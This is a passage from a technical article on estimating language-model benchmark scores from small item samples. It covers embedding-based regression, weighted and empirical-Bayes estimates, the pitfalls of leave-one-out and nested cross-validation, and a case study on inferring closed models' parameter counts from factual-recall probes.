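*SparseEval* doesn't include a plain average among its baselines, but we can roughly estimate its error from the standard error formula. For a model scoring near 60%, the average error would be 3.9 points with 100 random items, and reducing it to 0.84 would take about 20 times as many. With this many reference models, the method can therefore reduce the number of items needed by far more than a factor of two. The result is probably optimistic, because the leaderboard includes many variants of the same base models, so a random test model is likely to have closely related models among the other 4,800.

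### Regression on embedded responses

The estimators above see only whether an answer is right. Helm and colleagues use the text of the answers instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert every response to a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar texts get similar numbers. For free text they use an embedding model that produces 3,024 numbers per response. For multiple-choice items they simply record which option the model picked.
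2. For each pair of models, compute the distance between their embedded responses to the same k items.
3. Place all the models, including the target, in a space with eight dimensions so that the distances between points match those distances as closely as possible. The researchers call this the Data Kernel Perspective Space.
4. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression of the reference models' full scores on their eight coordinates, and apply it to the target's coordinates.

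The formula is

$$\hat{s}=\beta_0+\beta_1\psi_1+\dots+\beta_8\psi_8,$$

where the ψ are the target's coordinates. The regression has nine free numbers whatever the number of items, and up to 95 models supply the data.

This method doesn't require grading the target's answers, which helps when grading needs human experts or a slow simulation. The choice of embedding model matters mostly for very small samples. With a single item from one MATH subject, the best of six embedding models had about 20% less error than the worst, but with 30 or more items they performed about equally. Larger embedding models weren't consistently better.

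The method needs every model's responses to the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* relaxes this requirement by building a related space, the Product Kernel Perspective Space, from responses to items that can differ between models.

### When a flexible rule beats a linear one

The evidence on flexibility looks contradictory until one sets the number of reference models beside each result.

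| Study | Reference models | Inputs | Penalty in the linear version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SparseEval*, GSM8K | about 4,800 | item scores | none described | Network beats linear weights |
| Bowyer and colleagues, right-or-wrong scores | 15, 30, 50 | scores on 5% to 15% of items | yes, set by cross-validation | Quadratic kernel beats linear ridge, clearly with 30 and 50 models |
| Bowyer and colleagues, continuous scores | 5 to 52 | scores on 5% to 15% of items | yes, set by cross-validation | Linear ridge beats quadratic kernel |
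| Helm and colleagues | up to 95 | 8 coordinates | none | Least squares beats nearest neighbours |
| Ling and colleagues, 44 text benchmarks | few | scores on 2% to 50% of items | probably none | Network (11.9 points) beats linear weights (21.0), but the plain average (3.5) beats both |

With 4,800 reference models and at most 100 weights, a linear rule has at least 48 data points per weight. Chance patterns in the data therefore hardly affect it, and its remaining error comes from assuming a linear relation. A neural network can reduce that error because there are enough models to learn how the true relation curves. The researchers warn that gradient descent needs enough samples, though on HellaSwag the error stayed below one point with 20% of the training data, which is still almost 1,000 models.

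Helm and colleagues have about ten reference models for each free parameter, enough to fit least squares without a penalty. Nearest-neighbour regression estimates the target's full score as that of the closest reference model, or as the average of several close ones. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relation, but it needs a reference model near every possible target. Splitting each of eight dimensions in half produces 256 regions, more than twice the number of models. The paper's theorem shows that nearest-neighbour regression beats the plain average when there are enough reference models. With the numbers of reference models used in the paper's experiments, least squares had lower error than nearest neighbours on every task and for every number of items.

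On the largest benchmarks that Bowyer and colleagues used, even the linear rule has far more weights than data. On MMLU-Pro, 5% of the items is about 600, while there are at most 50 reference models. In such cases many rules would fit the data, and the choice among them depends almost entirely on the penalty. This makes it feasible to add pairs of items as well. A quadratic rule with a well-chosen penalty can be safer than a linear rule with none.

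Bowyer and colleagues tested continuous scores, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference text or the success rate over many attempts at a coding problem, and their results suggest that the type of score matters too. They suspect that such scores already contain the fine detail that right-or-wrong items provide only in combination, so the pairs add little except a greater risk of overfitting. They recommend using cross-validation to choose between the two versions, since both take little compute to fit.

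A linear rule can do much worse than the plain average. In the test by Ling and colleagues, the linear version of SparseEval had an error of 19.9 points when they ran 2% of the items and 20.0 when they ran half of them, while the plain average's error fell from 7.4 to 1.1 points. *SparseEval* describes no penalty on the linear weights, and Ling and colleagues probably used the same version. When a linear rule has many more weights than reference models, gradient descent can fit those models exactly while leaving most of the weights undetermined. If the weights start from small random values, as is usual, much of that randomness survives training and adds an arbitrary amount to the estimate for any new model. This would explain why running more items didn't help. A ridge penalty would shrink the undetermined weights to zero and pull the estimate towards the mean of the reference models.

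The network had the same problem in a milder form, so flexibility didn't cause it in this test. With few reference models, both linear and flexible rules need a strong penalty.

### Two baselines every estimator should beat

An estimator that uses other models' results combines the reference models' scores with the target's own answers. It is worth using only if it beats both the mean of the reference models' full scores and the plain average of the target's answers, which each use only one of these sources. The table compares both with the embedded-response regression of Helm and colleagues, who fitted it without any models from the test model's family. Errors are in points.

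| Task (all items) | Items run | Mean of reference models | Plain average | Regression on embedded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (2,047) | 1 | 9.3 | 46.2 | 9.0 |
| LegalBench (2,047) | 16 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| LegalBench (2,047) | 64 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| MedQA (1,000) | 1 | 13.1 | 42.9 | 11.7 |
| MedQA (1,000) | 16 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| MedQA (1,000) | 64 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 translation (678) | 1 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 3.9 |
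| WMT-14 translation (678) | 16 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| WMT-14 translation (678) | 64 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH (437) | 1 | 23.4 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| MATH (437) | 16 | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| MATH (437) | 64 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With one item from LegalBench, the regression's error is 81% lower than the plain average's, but guessing the reference models' mean score does almost as well. The target's one answer contributed only 0.3 points. The regression is more useful with 16 items, where its error is little more than half that of either baseline.

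On MATH, the plain average is more accurate than the regression by the time 16 items are graded, and with 64 items the regression's error is nearly twice as large. Comparing the regression only with the reference mean would hide this, because the regression has much lower error than the reference mean at every sample size. One plausible reason is that a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem can read almost the same, so their embeddings barely differ. Grading does distinguish them, and each extra graded item makes the plain average more accurate.

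How much the models differ also affects which baseline is harder to beat. On the translation task, the reference models have similar scores, so predicting their mean gives an error of only 4.9 points. Helm and colleagues also tested a one-parameter item response model on this task. With 64 items, its error was 12.8 points, more than twice as large, probably because this kind of model is designed for right-or-wrong answers and translation scores are continuous.

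### Weighted combinations

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the plain average and a regression. Let V be the variance of the plain average and E² the mean squared error of the regression. If their errors are independent, an estimate that gives weight w to the plain average and 1 − w to the regression has a mean squared error of w²V + (1 − w)²E². This is smallest when

$$w=\frac{E^2}{V+E^2}.$$

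The more accurate estimator gets more weight, and the combination has a smaller expected error than either estimator alone. gp-IRT uses a weight of the same form, with an approximate bias in place of E. The two errors are rarely independent, because both estimators depend on the same k answers, so the gain is usually smaller than the formula predicts.

Helm and colleagues use a simpler weight on the plain average, w = k/N. The estimate relies almost entirely on the regression when the evaluator has run few of the items, and equals the full score when the evaluator has run them all. Their combination had the lowest error, or close to it, in most of their tests. However, the precision of the plain average depends on k and hardly at all on N. With 64 items from a benchmark of 10,000, this rule would give the plain average a weight of 0.6%, however poor the regression.

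This weakness shows on MATH with 64 items, where the rule gives the plain average a weight of only 0.15. The combination misses by 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain average alone. If the standard errors are proportional to the reported errors of 3.9 points for the plain average and 7.0 for the other estimator, the formula above would give the plain average a weight of 0.76. If the errors were also independent, the combination would miss by about 3.4 points.

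The evaluator needs a reliable value for E to use the formula. If a flawed validation put the regression's error on MATH at 3 points instead of 7, the weight on the plain average would fall to 0.37. The combined estimate would then be off by about 4.6 points, more than the plain average alone.

### Estimates for subgroups

Weighted combinations are especially useful when an evaluator wants separate results for many small groups of items, such as categories of harmful request. Suppose a safety test has ten categories with 25 prompts each, and the target model fails on 20% of prompts overall but on 9 of 25, or 36%, in one category. With so few prompts, the sampling error for a typical category is about 8 percentage points, so some categories will look bad by chance.

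Empirical Bayes methods pull each category's average towards a common centre and use the data to decide how far. The estimate for category g is

$$\hat{\theta}_g=w_g\,\bar{s}_g+(1-w_g)\,\mu,\qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_g},$$

where $\bar{s}_g$ is the category's own average, μ is the overall rate, $V_g$ is the sampling variance of the category's average, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between categories. The evaluator estimates τ² by subtracting the typical sampling variance from the observed variance of the category averages, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. If the ten observed averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, τ² is 100 − 64 = 36, which means that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The weight on the category's own average is then 0.36, and the estimate for the category with nine failures is 26%.

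Results from other models can provide a better centre than the overall rate. If the reference models fail 15 percentage points more often in this category than on the whole test, the evaluator can use 35% as the centre instead of 20%. With the same weight, the estimate becomes 35%. In a full analysis, the weight would also change, because τ² would measure how much the target's true rates differ from these predicted centres.

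Pulling estimates towards a centre lowers the average error across categories, but it can hide the category that matters most. If the target's true failure rate in one category were 50%, the first version of the estimate would average only 31% over repeated samples. For a safety test, the evaluator should therefore also publish each category's raw count with its own interval, and treat a high count as a reason to run more prompts in that category.

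## Leave-one-out error on small sets, and how it misleads

The best weight for a regression in a combined estimate depends on the regression's error on new models, which the evaluator has to measure. With only a few dozen reference models, holding out a quarter of them leaves too few for both fitting and testing. The usual alternative is leave-one-out cross-validation:

1. Take one of the M reference models out of the table.
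2. Carry out the whole fitting procedure on the other M − 1 models.
3. Predict the removed model's full score from its k item scores and record the error.
4. Put it back, do the same for every other model, and average the M errors.

### The shortcut for least squares

Least squares doesn't need M separate fits. If $e_i$ is model i's residual (its full score minus the fitted value) in a single fit to all M models, its error when left out is

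$$e_i^{\text{out}}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the model's leverage. Leverage is the number of points by which the fitted value for model i moves when that model's own full score changes by one point. A model with a leverage close to 1 pulls the rule almost all the way to its own score, so a small residual there is no sign of accuracy.

In the ten-item table, suppose the rule has one input, the number of right answers on items 2, 5, 7 and 9. Fitting the rule by least squares gives a prediction of 22% plus 14 percentage points per right answer.

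| Model | Right answers | Full score | Fitted | Residual | Leverage | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0.65 | 5.7 |
| B | 3 | 60 | 64 | −4 | 0.35 | −6.2 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 22 | −2 | 0.65 | −5.7 |

The residuals average 3.0 points in size and the leave-one-out errors 5.9, almost twice as much.

Leverages add up to the number of coefficients, including the constant, so their average is that number divided by M, the number of models. With 10 models and 9 coefficients, the average is 0.9. If every model had that leverage, each left-out error would be ten times its residual, and a rule that seems to fit within half a point would miss new models by about five points. With 100 models and the same 9 coefficients, left-out errors would be only about 10% larger than the residuals.

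The formula also holds for ridge regression if the penalty is fixed. It fails for the lasso, because removing one case can change which weights are zero. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, gives an algorithm that tracks those changes and computes the exact error for every penalty. It took 3.4 seconds on a dataset of 71 bacterial cultures with 4,088 gene measurements each, which is about the same ratio of measurements to cases as in benchmark data.

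### When leave-one-out error is trustworthy

Leave-one-out error is nearly unbiased if the evaluator fixed the whole procedure in advance and the reference models are independent draws from the population the target comes from. Its average over many such sets equals the expected error of the procedure when fitted to M − 1 models. The target's estimate will come from a fit to all M models, so leave-one-out error is usually very slightly too high.

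Validation with fewer, larger folds has more of this bias. Burn cites the statistician Prabir Burman's result that the bias of v-fold validation is about c/(M(v − 1)), where M is the number of models and c depends on the problem. For 20 models this is c/80 with five folds, c/180 with ten and c/380 with leave-one-out. The result assumes a fixed number of inputs and a large M, so it may not hold for a regression with 9 coefficients and 10 models.

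Published error estimates are more often too low than too high, usually because the models were not independent or the procedure was not fixed.

### Near-copies among the reference models

Suppose an evaluator has 20 reference models, two from each of ten families. Full scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across families, and the two models in a family differ by 2 points. The evaluator estimates scores with nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the score of the reference model with the most similar answers. In the worst case, similar answers identify a model's family but give no other information about its score.

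When the evaluator leaves out one model, its twin is still in the table. The rule picks the twin every time, so the leave-one-out error is 2 points. A target from an eleventh family has no twin, so the rule picks what amounts to a random family and misses by 17 points on average. Guessing the mean of the reference models, without using the target's answers, would miss by only about 12.5 points.

Real models' answers reveal their family. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared pairs of models on rare facts that both got wrong. Pairs that shared the same weights gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time, while the median for pairs from different companies was zero.

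Using ten random folds instead does not help. With two models per fold, a model's twin is among the 18 training models about 95% of the time. Repeating the split does not help either, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*. The result becomes more stable but still measures the wrong thing. In their medical example, 600 short brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the aim is to predict for new people.

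The remedy is to leave out everything that shares an origin, but how much to leave out depends on the target. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a model already in the table, its relatives belong in the fit, and ordinary leave-one-out error may be about right. Helm and colleagues left out whole families and describe the resulting errors as conservative for this reason.

The harm from near-copies also depends on the estimator. In a regression with two coefficients, each model has only a small influence on the line, so the prediction for a held-out model can't depend much on its near-copy. A nearest-neighbour rule, or a flexible rule with a weak penalty, can base that prediction almost entirely on the near-copy.

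### Choosing the estimator with the lowest error

Evaluators usually try several penalties, numbers of items, kernels and ways of choosing items, then report the error of the best combination. Suppose 100 estimators all have a true error of 3.0 points, and each validation error is off by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the best one's reported error averages about 1.75 points, although its error on new models is still 3.0. With ten estimators, the reported error would average 2.2.

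Assuming independent noise exaggerates the problem, because evaluators normally test all candidates on the same models. A set of unusually easy models lowers every candidate's error without favouring any of them. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's reported error is about 2.4 points instead of 1.75. Errors for neighbouring values of a single penalty are even more strongly correlated, so tuning one penalty usually adds little optimism. In Burn's analysis of 442 diabetes patients, lasso settings with seven, eight and nine active inputs had relative errors of 0.5005, 0.5006 and 0.5009. Picking the lowest hardly changes the reported error, but it doesn't show that seven inputs are better than nine.

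Choosing by leave-one-out error can still be worthwhile. If the true errors of the 100 candidates also varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 around 3.0, the winner would have a true error of about 2.1, much better than a candidate picked at random. Its reported error would be about 1.2, which would overstate its accuracy.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that the bias from over-fitting the selection criterion is often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. They argue that low variance in the criterion matters at least as much as low bias, because a search favors models that score well by chance. By that standard, the fact that leave-one-out error is nearly unbiased is a weak reason to trust the winner of a long search.

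### Items and features chosen before the loop

Leave-one-out validation tests only the steps that the evaluator repeats each time a model is left out. If the evaluator chose the items using results from all M models, the left-out model has already influenced the rule used to predict it.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 reference models and 1,000 candidate features unrelated to their full scores. The feature that correlates most strongly with those scores will typically have a correlation of about 0.7, positive or negative, so a regression on it seems to explain nearly half of the variance. Leaving out one model at a time afterwards barely exposes the coincidence, because the evaluator picked the feature for its fit to all 20 models. To test the choice, the evaluator would have to search the 1,000 features again each time a model is left out, using only the other 19.

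*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which choosing features on the pooled data inflated the results considerably more than tuning parameters did. Ordinary k-fold validation was strongly biased for small samples, and some bias remained even with 1,000 cases. The work began with a review of studies that use machine learning to identify autistic people, which found that studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy.

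#### A selection rule based on fit

Helm and colleagues propose a way to choose items that makes this problem easy to quantify. They draw many random sets of items, fit their eight-coordinate regression to the reference models for each set, and keep the set with the highest R², the share of variance in full scores that the regression explains. They measure this R² on the same models they used to fit the regression.

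With p features of pure noise and M models, the expected R² is p/(M − 1). For a single set of eight features and 20 models, that is 8/19, or 0.42. If the evaluator compared 100 unrelated sets of eight, the best would have an R² of about 0.8. With 90 models, the expected value for a single set falls to 0.09.

The R² of the winning set therefore doesn't measure accuracy when M is 20. It could still rank the sets well, because every set has eight coordinates and so gets the same boost to its R². Helm and colleagues found evidence for this on one subject of the MATH test, counting and probability, where they drew sets of eight items and measured errors on model families left out of the fit. Sets with a higher R² on the reference models tended to have lower errors on the left-out models. The set with the highest R² beat the average random set for nearly every left-out model, both with 20 reference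 models and with all of them. The advantage shrank as the number of items grew.

That experiment measures the benefit of the search on models the search didn't use, so the optimism in R² doesn't affect the result. An evaluator can use the same criterion safely by searching on some models and then measuring the error on others.

### The noise in a validation error

Even without copies or selection, an error measured on 20 models is imprecise. If an estimator's errors follow a bell curve and the mean absolute error is 3.0 points, the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives the mean a standard error of about 0.5 points, the noise assumed in the example with 100 estimators. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 4 points. An interval of half a point either way would require about 80 models.

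This calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, but any two leave-one-out fits share 18 of their 19 models. If the errors have variance σ² and every pair has a covariance of γ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\gamma.$$

A correlation of only 0.05 between errors would raise the standard error from 0.5 to 0.7 points. This correlation can't be estimated from the spread of the 20 errors, because whatever the errors have in common shifts them all together and leaves the spread unchanged. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves more generally that no formula applied to the errors from a single round of k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean for every distribution of the data. Approximate or deliberately cautious estimates are still possible, but a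 standard error computed from the folds is usually too small.

Varoquaux (2018), in *Cross-validation failure*, made the same point about brain imaging, where many studies have 100 subjects or fewer. With 100 cases, the error bars on classification accuracy were about ±10 percentage points, and the standard error across folds strongly understated them. Sampling alone explains most of the width of these error bars, since a classifier that is right 75% of the time has a 95% interval of ±8.5 points on 100 independent cases.

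With 20 reference models, evaluators therefore can't tell an estimator with an error of 2.5 points from one with an error of 3.0 by looking at the two averages separately. Comparing the estimators' errors on each model is more precise, for the same reason that comparing two models is more precise when both answer the same items. If the two estimators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Even then, evaluators would usually miss a true difference of half a point.

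### Leave-one-out against ten folds

A common textbook warning is that leave-one-out error varies more from sample to sample than ten-fold error does. The argument is that the M fits are nearly identical, so their errors are strongly correlated and averaging them removes little noise. Baygin and colleagues list high variance as a typical feature of leave-one-out validation, though they describe the entries in their table as tendencies, not guarantees.

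Burn disputes the warning, writing that leave-one-out may have no more variance than validation with fewer folds. Under Burman's conditions, the variance of the gap between leave-one-out error and true prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as the variance of an ordinary average does. Later work that Burn cites extends such bounds to some penalized regressions in which the number of inputs grows with the number of cases.

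The textbook argument can fail even for the simplest rule, which predicts each model's full score as the mean of the other models' scores. The leave-one-out mean squared error is then exactly M/(M − 1) times the sample variance of the scores, so it varies only as the sample variance does. Ten-fold error is also a multiple of the sample variance on average, but it depends on which models land in the same fold, which adds noise. For this rule, ten-fold error has slightly more bias and more variance than leave-one-out error.

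The answer probably depends on how stable the procedure is. For ridge regression with a sensible penalty, removing one model barely changes the rule, and leave-one-out should do at least as well. Leave-one-out can be erratic for procedures that change abruptly when one case is removed, such as a search for the single best item. Burn's simulations address the related question of whether a faster approximation to leave-one-out chooses the lasso penalty as well as the exact version. With 800 or 1,600 cases, the two gave relative prediction errors within 0.002 of each other. This supports the approximation, but those samples are far larger than most sets of reference models.

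For an evaluator with 20 models, this dispute matters less than copies and selection. Leave-one-out has practical advantages, since its result doesn't depend on a random split and the shortcut means it needs almost no extra computation for ridge. With an unstable procedure, ten-fold validation is worth repeating over several random splits to see how much the error varies.

### When leave-one-out is too pessimistic

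Leave-one-out can also make an estimator look worse than it is. One example is a rule that predicts each left-out model's score as the mean of the other models' scores. Removing a high-scoring model lowers that mean, and removing a low-scoring one raises it. In the ten-item table, the rule predicts 40% for A (which scored 80%), 46.7% for B (60%), 53.3% for C (40%) and 60% for D (20%). The predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the actual scores, so the rule appears to rank the models in reverse order even though it uses no information about the model it is predicting.

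Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) call this distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. It matters because most regressions pull their predictions towards the mean of the data they were fitted to. With 20 models, leaving out a model that scores one point higher lowers that mean by 1/19 of a point, or about 0.05. A heavily penalized rule whose predictions rise by only 0.04 points per point of true score would order new models correctly, but its leave-one-out correlation would be negative.

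Measures based on ranking have the same problem. Suppose 10 of 20 models are unsafe, and an evaluator wants to predict which ones. When an unsafe model is left out, 9 of the remaining 19 are unsafe, and when a safe one is left out, 10 of 19 are. If the evaluator uses that share as the left-out model's predicted risk, every safe model gets a higher risk than every unsafe one. The area under the ROC curve, the usual ranking measure, is then 0, when it should be 0.5 for an uninformative rule.

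The average error is much less affected. Predicting the mean of the other 19 models raises it by about 5% compared with using the mean of all 20. The effect on R² computed from leave-one-out predictions is in between. For this rule, R² is −0.11 with 20 models and −0.23 with 10, when it should be close to zero.

Austin and colleagues found that the effect also leads evaluators to choose penalties that are too weak, because a weaker penalty pulls predictions less strongly towards the shifted mean. They rebalance the data by removing more cases from each fit, so that the average of the remaining cases no longer depends on which case is left out. For estimates of a full score, a simpler precaution is to use average error for both selection and reporting, and to report the leave-one-out error of the reference mean alongside it.

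### Nested validation

Nested validation repairs the optimism from selection by putting every choice inside the loop:

1. Take out one reference model, or one whole family if there are near-copies.
2. Using only the remaining models, choose the items, compute a leave-one-out error for every candidate estimator, and keep the best candidate. Refit it to all the remaining models.
3. Predict the full score of each model taken out in step 1 and record the error.
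4. Put the models back, repeat for every other model or family, and average the errors from step 3.
5. Carry out step 2 once more on all M models. The result is the estimator to use on the target.

The evaluator uses the errors from step 2 only for selection and never reports them. In the example with 100 equally good estimators, the lowest error in step 2 would still be about 1.75 points, but the average from step 4 would be close to 3.0. The selected items and penalties may differ between rounds, so the reported error describes the whole procedure rather than any particular rule it produced.

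If step 1 removes families, step 2 should too. Otherwise the inner loop will tend to select estimators that rely on twins, and the outer loop will correctly show that they do badly on new families.

In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, nested validation and a single split into training and test data both gave unbiased results at every sample size. The single split takes much less computation but measures the error on fewer cases.

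#### Cost

Nested validation with $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and C candidates takes $K_o(K_iC+1)$ fits. For 20 models, leave-one-out in both loops and 100 candidates, that is 20 × (19 × 100 + 1) = 38,020 fits. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNet, they would take 13 minutes for ridge and about two years for gp-IRT. The shortcut replaces the 19 inner fits per candidate with one, which reduces the ridge calculation to 2,020 fits. The reference results already exist, so no model has to be run on any more items.

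#### Limits with few models

With 20 models, nested validation still leaves the same sampling noise of half a point or more in the outer error, and Baygin and colleagues note that the variance of this error is generally higher than in simpler designs. The inner loop has only 19 models, so when two good candidates differ by only 0.3 points, it will often pick the wrong one. With five reference models, the inner loop has four, and its choice is close to random.

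Nested validation corrects only for choices made inside it. If an evaluator runs it on ten different procedures and reports the lowest outer error, that figure will tend to be too low because it was selected for being the lowest.

When M is small, it is often better to make fewer choices. An evaluator could choose random items and ridge regression before looking at any errors, leaving only the penalty to tune. Baygin and colleagues similarly argue that nested cross-validation adds work but little benefit when a fully specified procedure is tested once on a large, untouched set. The plain average needs no cross-validation because its standard error can be computed from the target's own answers.

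### Estimating the size of closed models

A 2026 study by Li, which tried to estimate the sizes of commercial AI models, shows what a good leave-one-out error can and cannot support. Companies seldom disclose how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their models have. Li reasoned that obscure facts have to be stored because they can't be worked out, so a model that stores more of them must be larger. He wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and ran them on 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. He then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy.

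The line has an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each open model in turn, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

With two coefficients and 93 models, the average leverage is only 0.02, so leaving a model out changes its error by about 2%. Overfitting was never a serious risk, and passing this test adds little to what the residuals already show. The result does show that, among the models in the set, accuracy on these questions closely follows model size across four orders of magnitude.

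#### Related and excluded models

Many of the open models in Li's results are related, including three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, several releases of DeepSeek V3 and GLM, and the same weights run with and without a reasoning mode. The list doesn't show which of them are among the 93 models. Related models can't lower the leave-one-out error of a straight-line fit the way they lower that of a nearest-neighbour rule, but they do make the 93 errors less informative than 93 independent ones. For example, the estimates for GLM 4.6 and 4.7 are 2.9 and 3.0 times their true size, and those for the two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash are 5.4 and 4.1 times. If each developer's training methods shift all its models together, the number of independent cases is closer to 19, the number of companies in the set.

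Li also removed some models before fitting the line, describing them as pathological refusers and outliers degraded by later training. His full results include errors much larger than a factor of three. He estimates 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3, which has 405 billion, and 8 billion for a modified DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion. These were probably among the models he removed. If so, the figure of 1.48 applies only to models that behave normally, and nobody can check whether a closed model would have qualified. His estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

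Some of the selection happened outside the leave-one-out loop. Six landmark models determined each question's tier, and Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Five of the six landmarks are also in the set of 93, and refitting the line without one of them doesn't undo its influence on the questions. This seems to affect the error only slightly, however, since the line misses those five by factors of roughly 1.2 to 2.8, no better than it does for other models.

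#### The same error with different answers

More seriously, leave-one-out error doesn't distinguish between Li's possible scoring rules. A wrong answer can count as zero or carry a penalty. If it carries a penalty, the evaluator can either let a tier's score go below zero or set a floor at zero. Li reports results for each combination, some of which are in this table.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Median leave-one-out error | Estimated size of GPT-5.5 (trillions of parameters) |
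|---|---|---|---|
| None | no effect | 1.48× | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | yes | 1.48× | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | no | 1.56× | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | yes | 1.57× | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | no | 1.55× | 2.2 |
| 1 | yes | 1.65× | 4.9 |
| 1 | no | 1.77× | 1.5 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the floor changes the leave-one-out error by about 1% but doubles the estimate for GPT-5.5. Li can check the scoring rules only on the open models, where they agree fairly well. They disagree on the closed models. He now uses no penalty because that leaves readers no setting to adjust.

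Two other checks had less effect. Removing 89 ambiguous questions raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and moved the estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%. Li also refitted the line using only the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their parameters for each word. Most leading closed models probably resemble these. The new line was slightly worse at estimating the sizes of those 41 models (1.58 against 1.52) and raised the highest estimates by about 18%.

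The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a leave-one-out error of 1.59 on 89 models. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code applied a floor, although the paper said it did not. Removing the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, below the original 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. In a reply, Li said he had chosen his settings by maximizing R² on the open models and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper gives GPT-5.5 an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which accounts for the scatter among open models under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule.

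## Validating on new model families and stronger models

Li's scoring rules agreed on the open models he could check but disagreed on the closed models he wanted to measure. Evaluators run the same risk whenever the target model differs from the reference models. They can test for this beforehand because they already know every reference model's full score. To do so, they can split the reference models into two groups that differ from each other in the same way the target will differ from the whole set.

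### Three splits and the questions they answer

In each split, the evaluator runs the whole procedure, including choosing items and penalties, on one group of models and measures its error on the other group. The procedure should have a lower error than the plain average of the held-out models' answers to random items.

For a family split, the evaluator groups the models by developer line or base model, keeping each fine-tuned version with the model it came from. The evaluator then fits the procedure on all families but one, measures the error on the family left out, and repeats this for every family. The resulting error shows how well the procedure would estimate the behavior of a model from a new family.

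For a date split, the evaluator picks a cutoff, fits on the models released before it and tests on those released after it. The evaluator must also remove new entries that duplicate an old model under another name. The test error shows how today's procedure would have performed on the releases that followed, with their mix of new developers, new training methods and higher scores.

For a score split, the evaluator ranks the models by full score, fits on the weak ones and tests on the strong ones. This covers only the narrower case where the target beats every reference model.

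Splitting models by date or score can also leave fewer models to fit on than ordinary cross-validation does, which by itself raises the error. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) therefore compares each date split with 50 random splits of the same models into groups of the same sizes. If the random splits give equally large errors, the errors are due to the small number of models used for fitting rather than to the date.

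### Leaving out whole families

Helm and colleagues used a family split for the regression on embedded responses described earlier. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Pick one model family to hold out.
2. Draw a number of reference models at random from the other families.
3. Draw k items at random from the benchmark.
4. Place the reference models and the held-out family together in the eight-dimensional space, using their responses to those k items.
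5. Fit the regression to the reference models' coordinates and full scores.
6. Predict the full score of every model in the held-out family.

The procedure was repeated 1,024 times for each combination of reference-set size and k, and the absolute errors were averaged over all held-out models. The held-out family's responses help shape the space in step 4. This is not a leak, because an evaluator also has the target's responses to the k items, and the fit uses no full score from the held-out family.

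The protocol removes the target's close relatives from the reference models, but when a strong family is held out, strong models from other developers usually remain. The regression therefore seldom has to predict a score higher than any reference model's. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that nearest-neighbour prediction may fail when the target is much better than all the reference models, because it can never predict a score above the best of theirs. Their least-squares regression can predict higher scores, but they write that predicting beyond the reference models would require stronger assumptions about how the task, the models and the embeddings are related.

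Smola measured how much prediction accuracy drops for unseen model families in a related problem, where the aim is to predict scores on whole benchmarks rather than individual items. A new model is run on five complete benchmarks, and a regression based on the correlations between benchmarks predicts its scores on the rest. On MMLU's subjects, the R² of these predictions was 0.92 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.90 for held-out families. It fell from 0.77 to 0.62 on MTEB, a suite for text-embedding models, and from 0.72 to 0.38 on HELM Lite.

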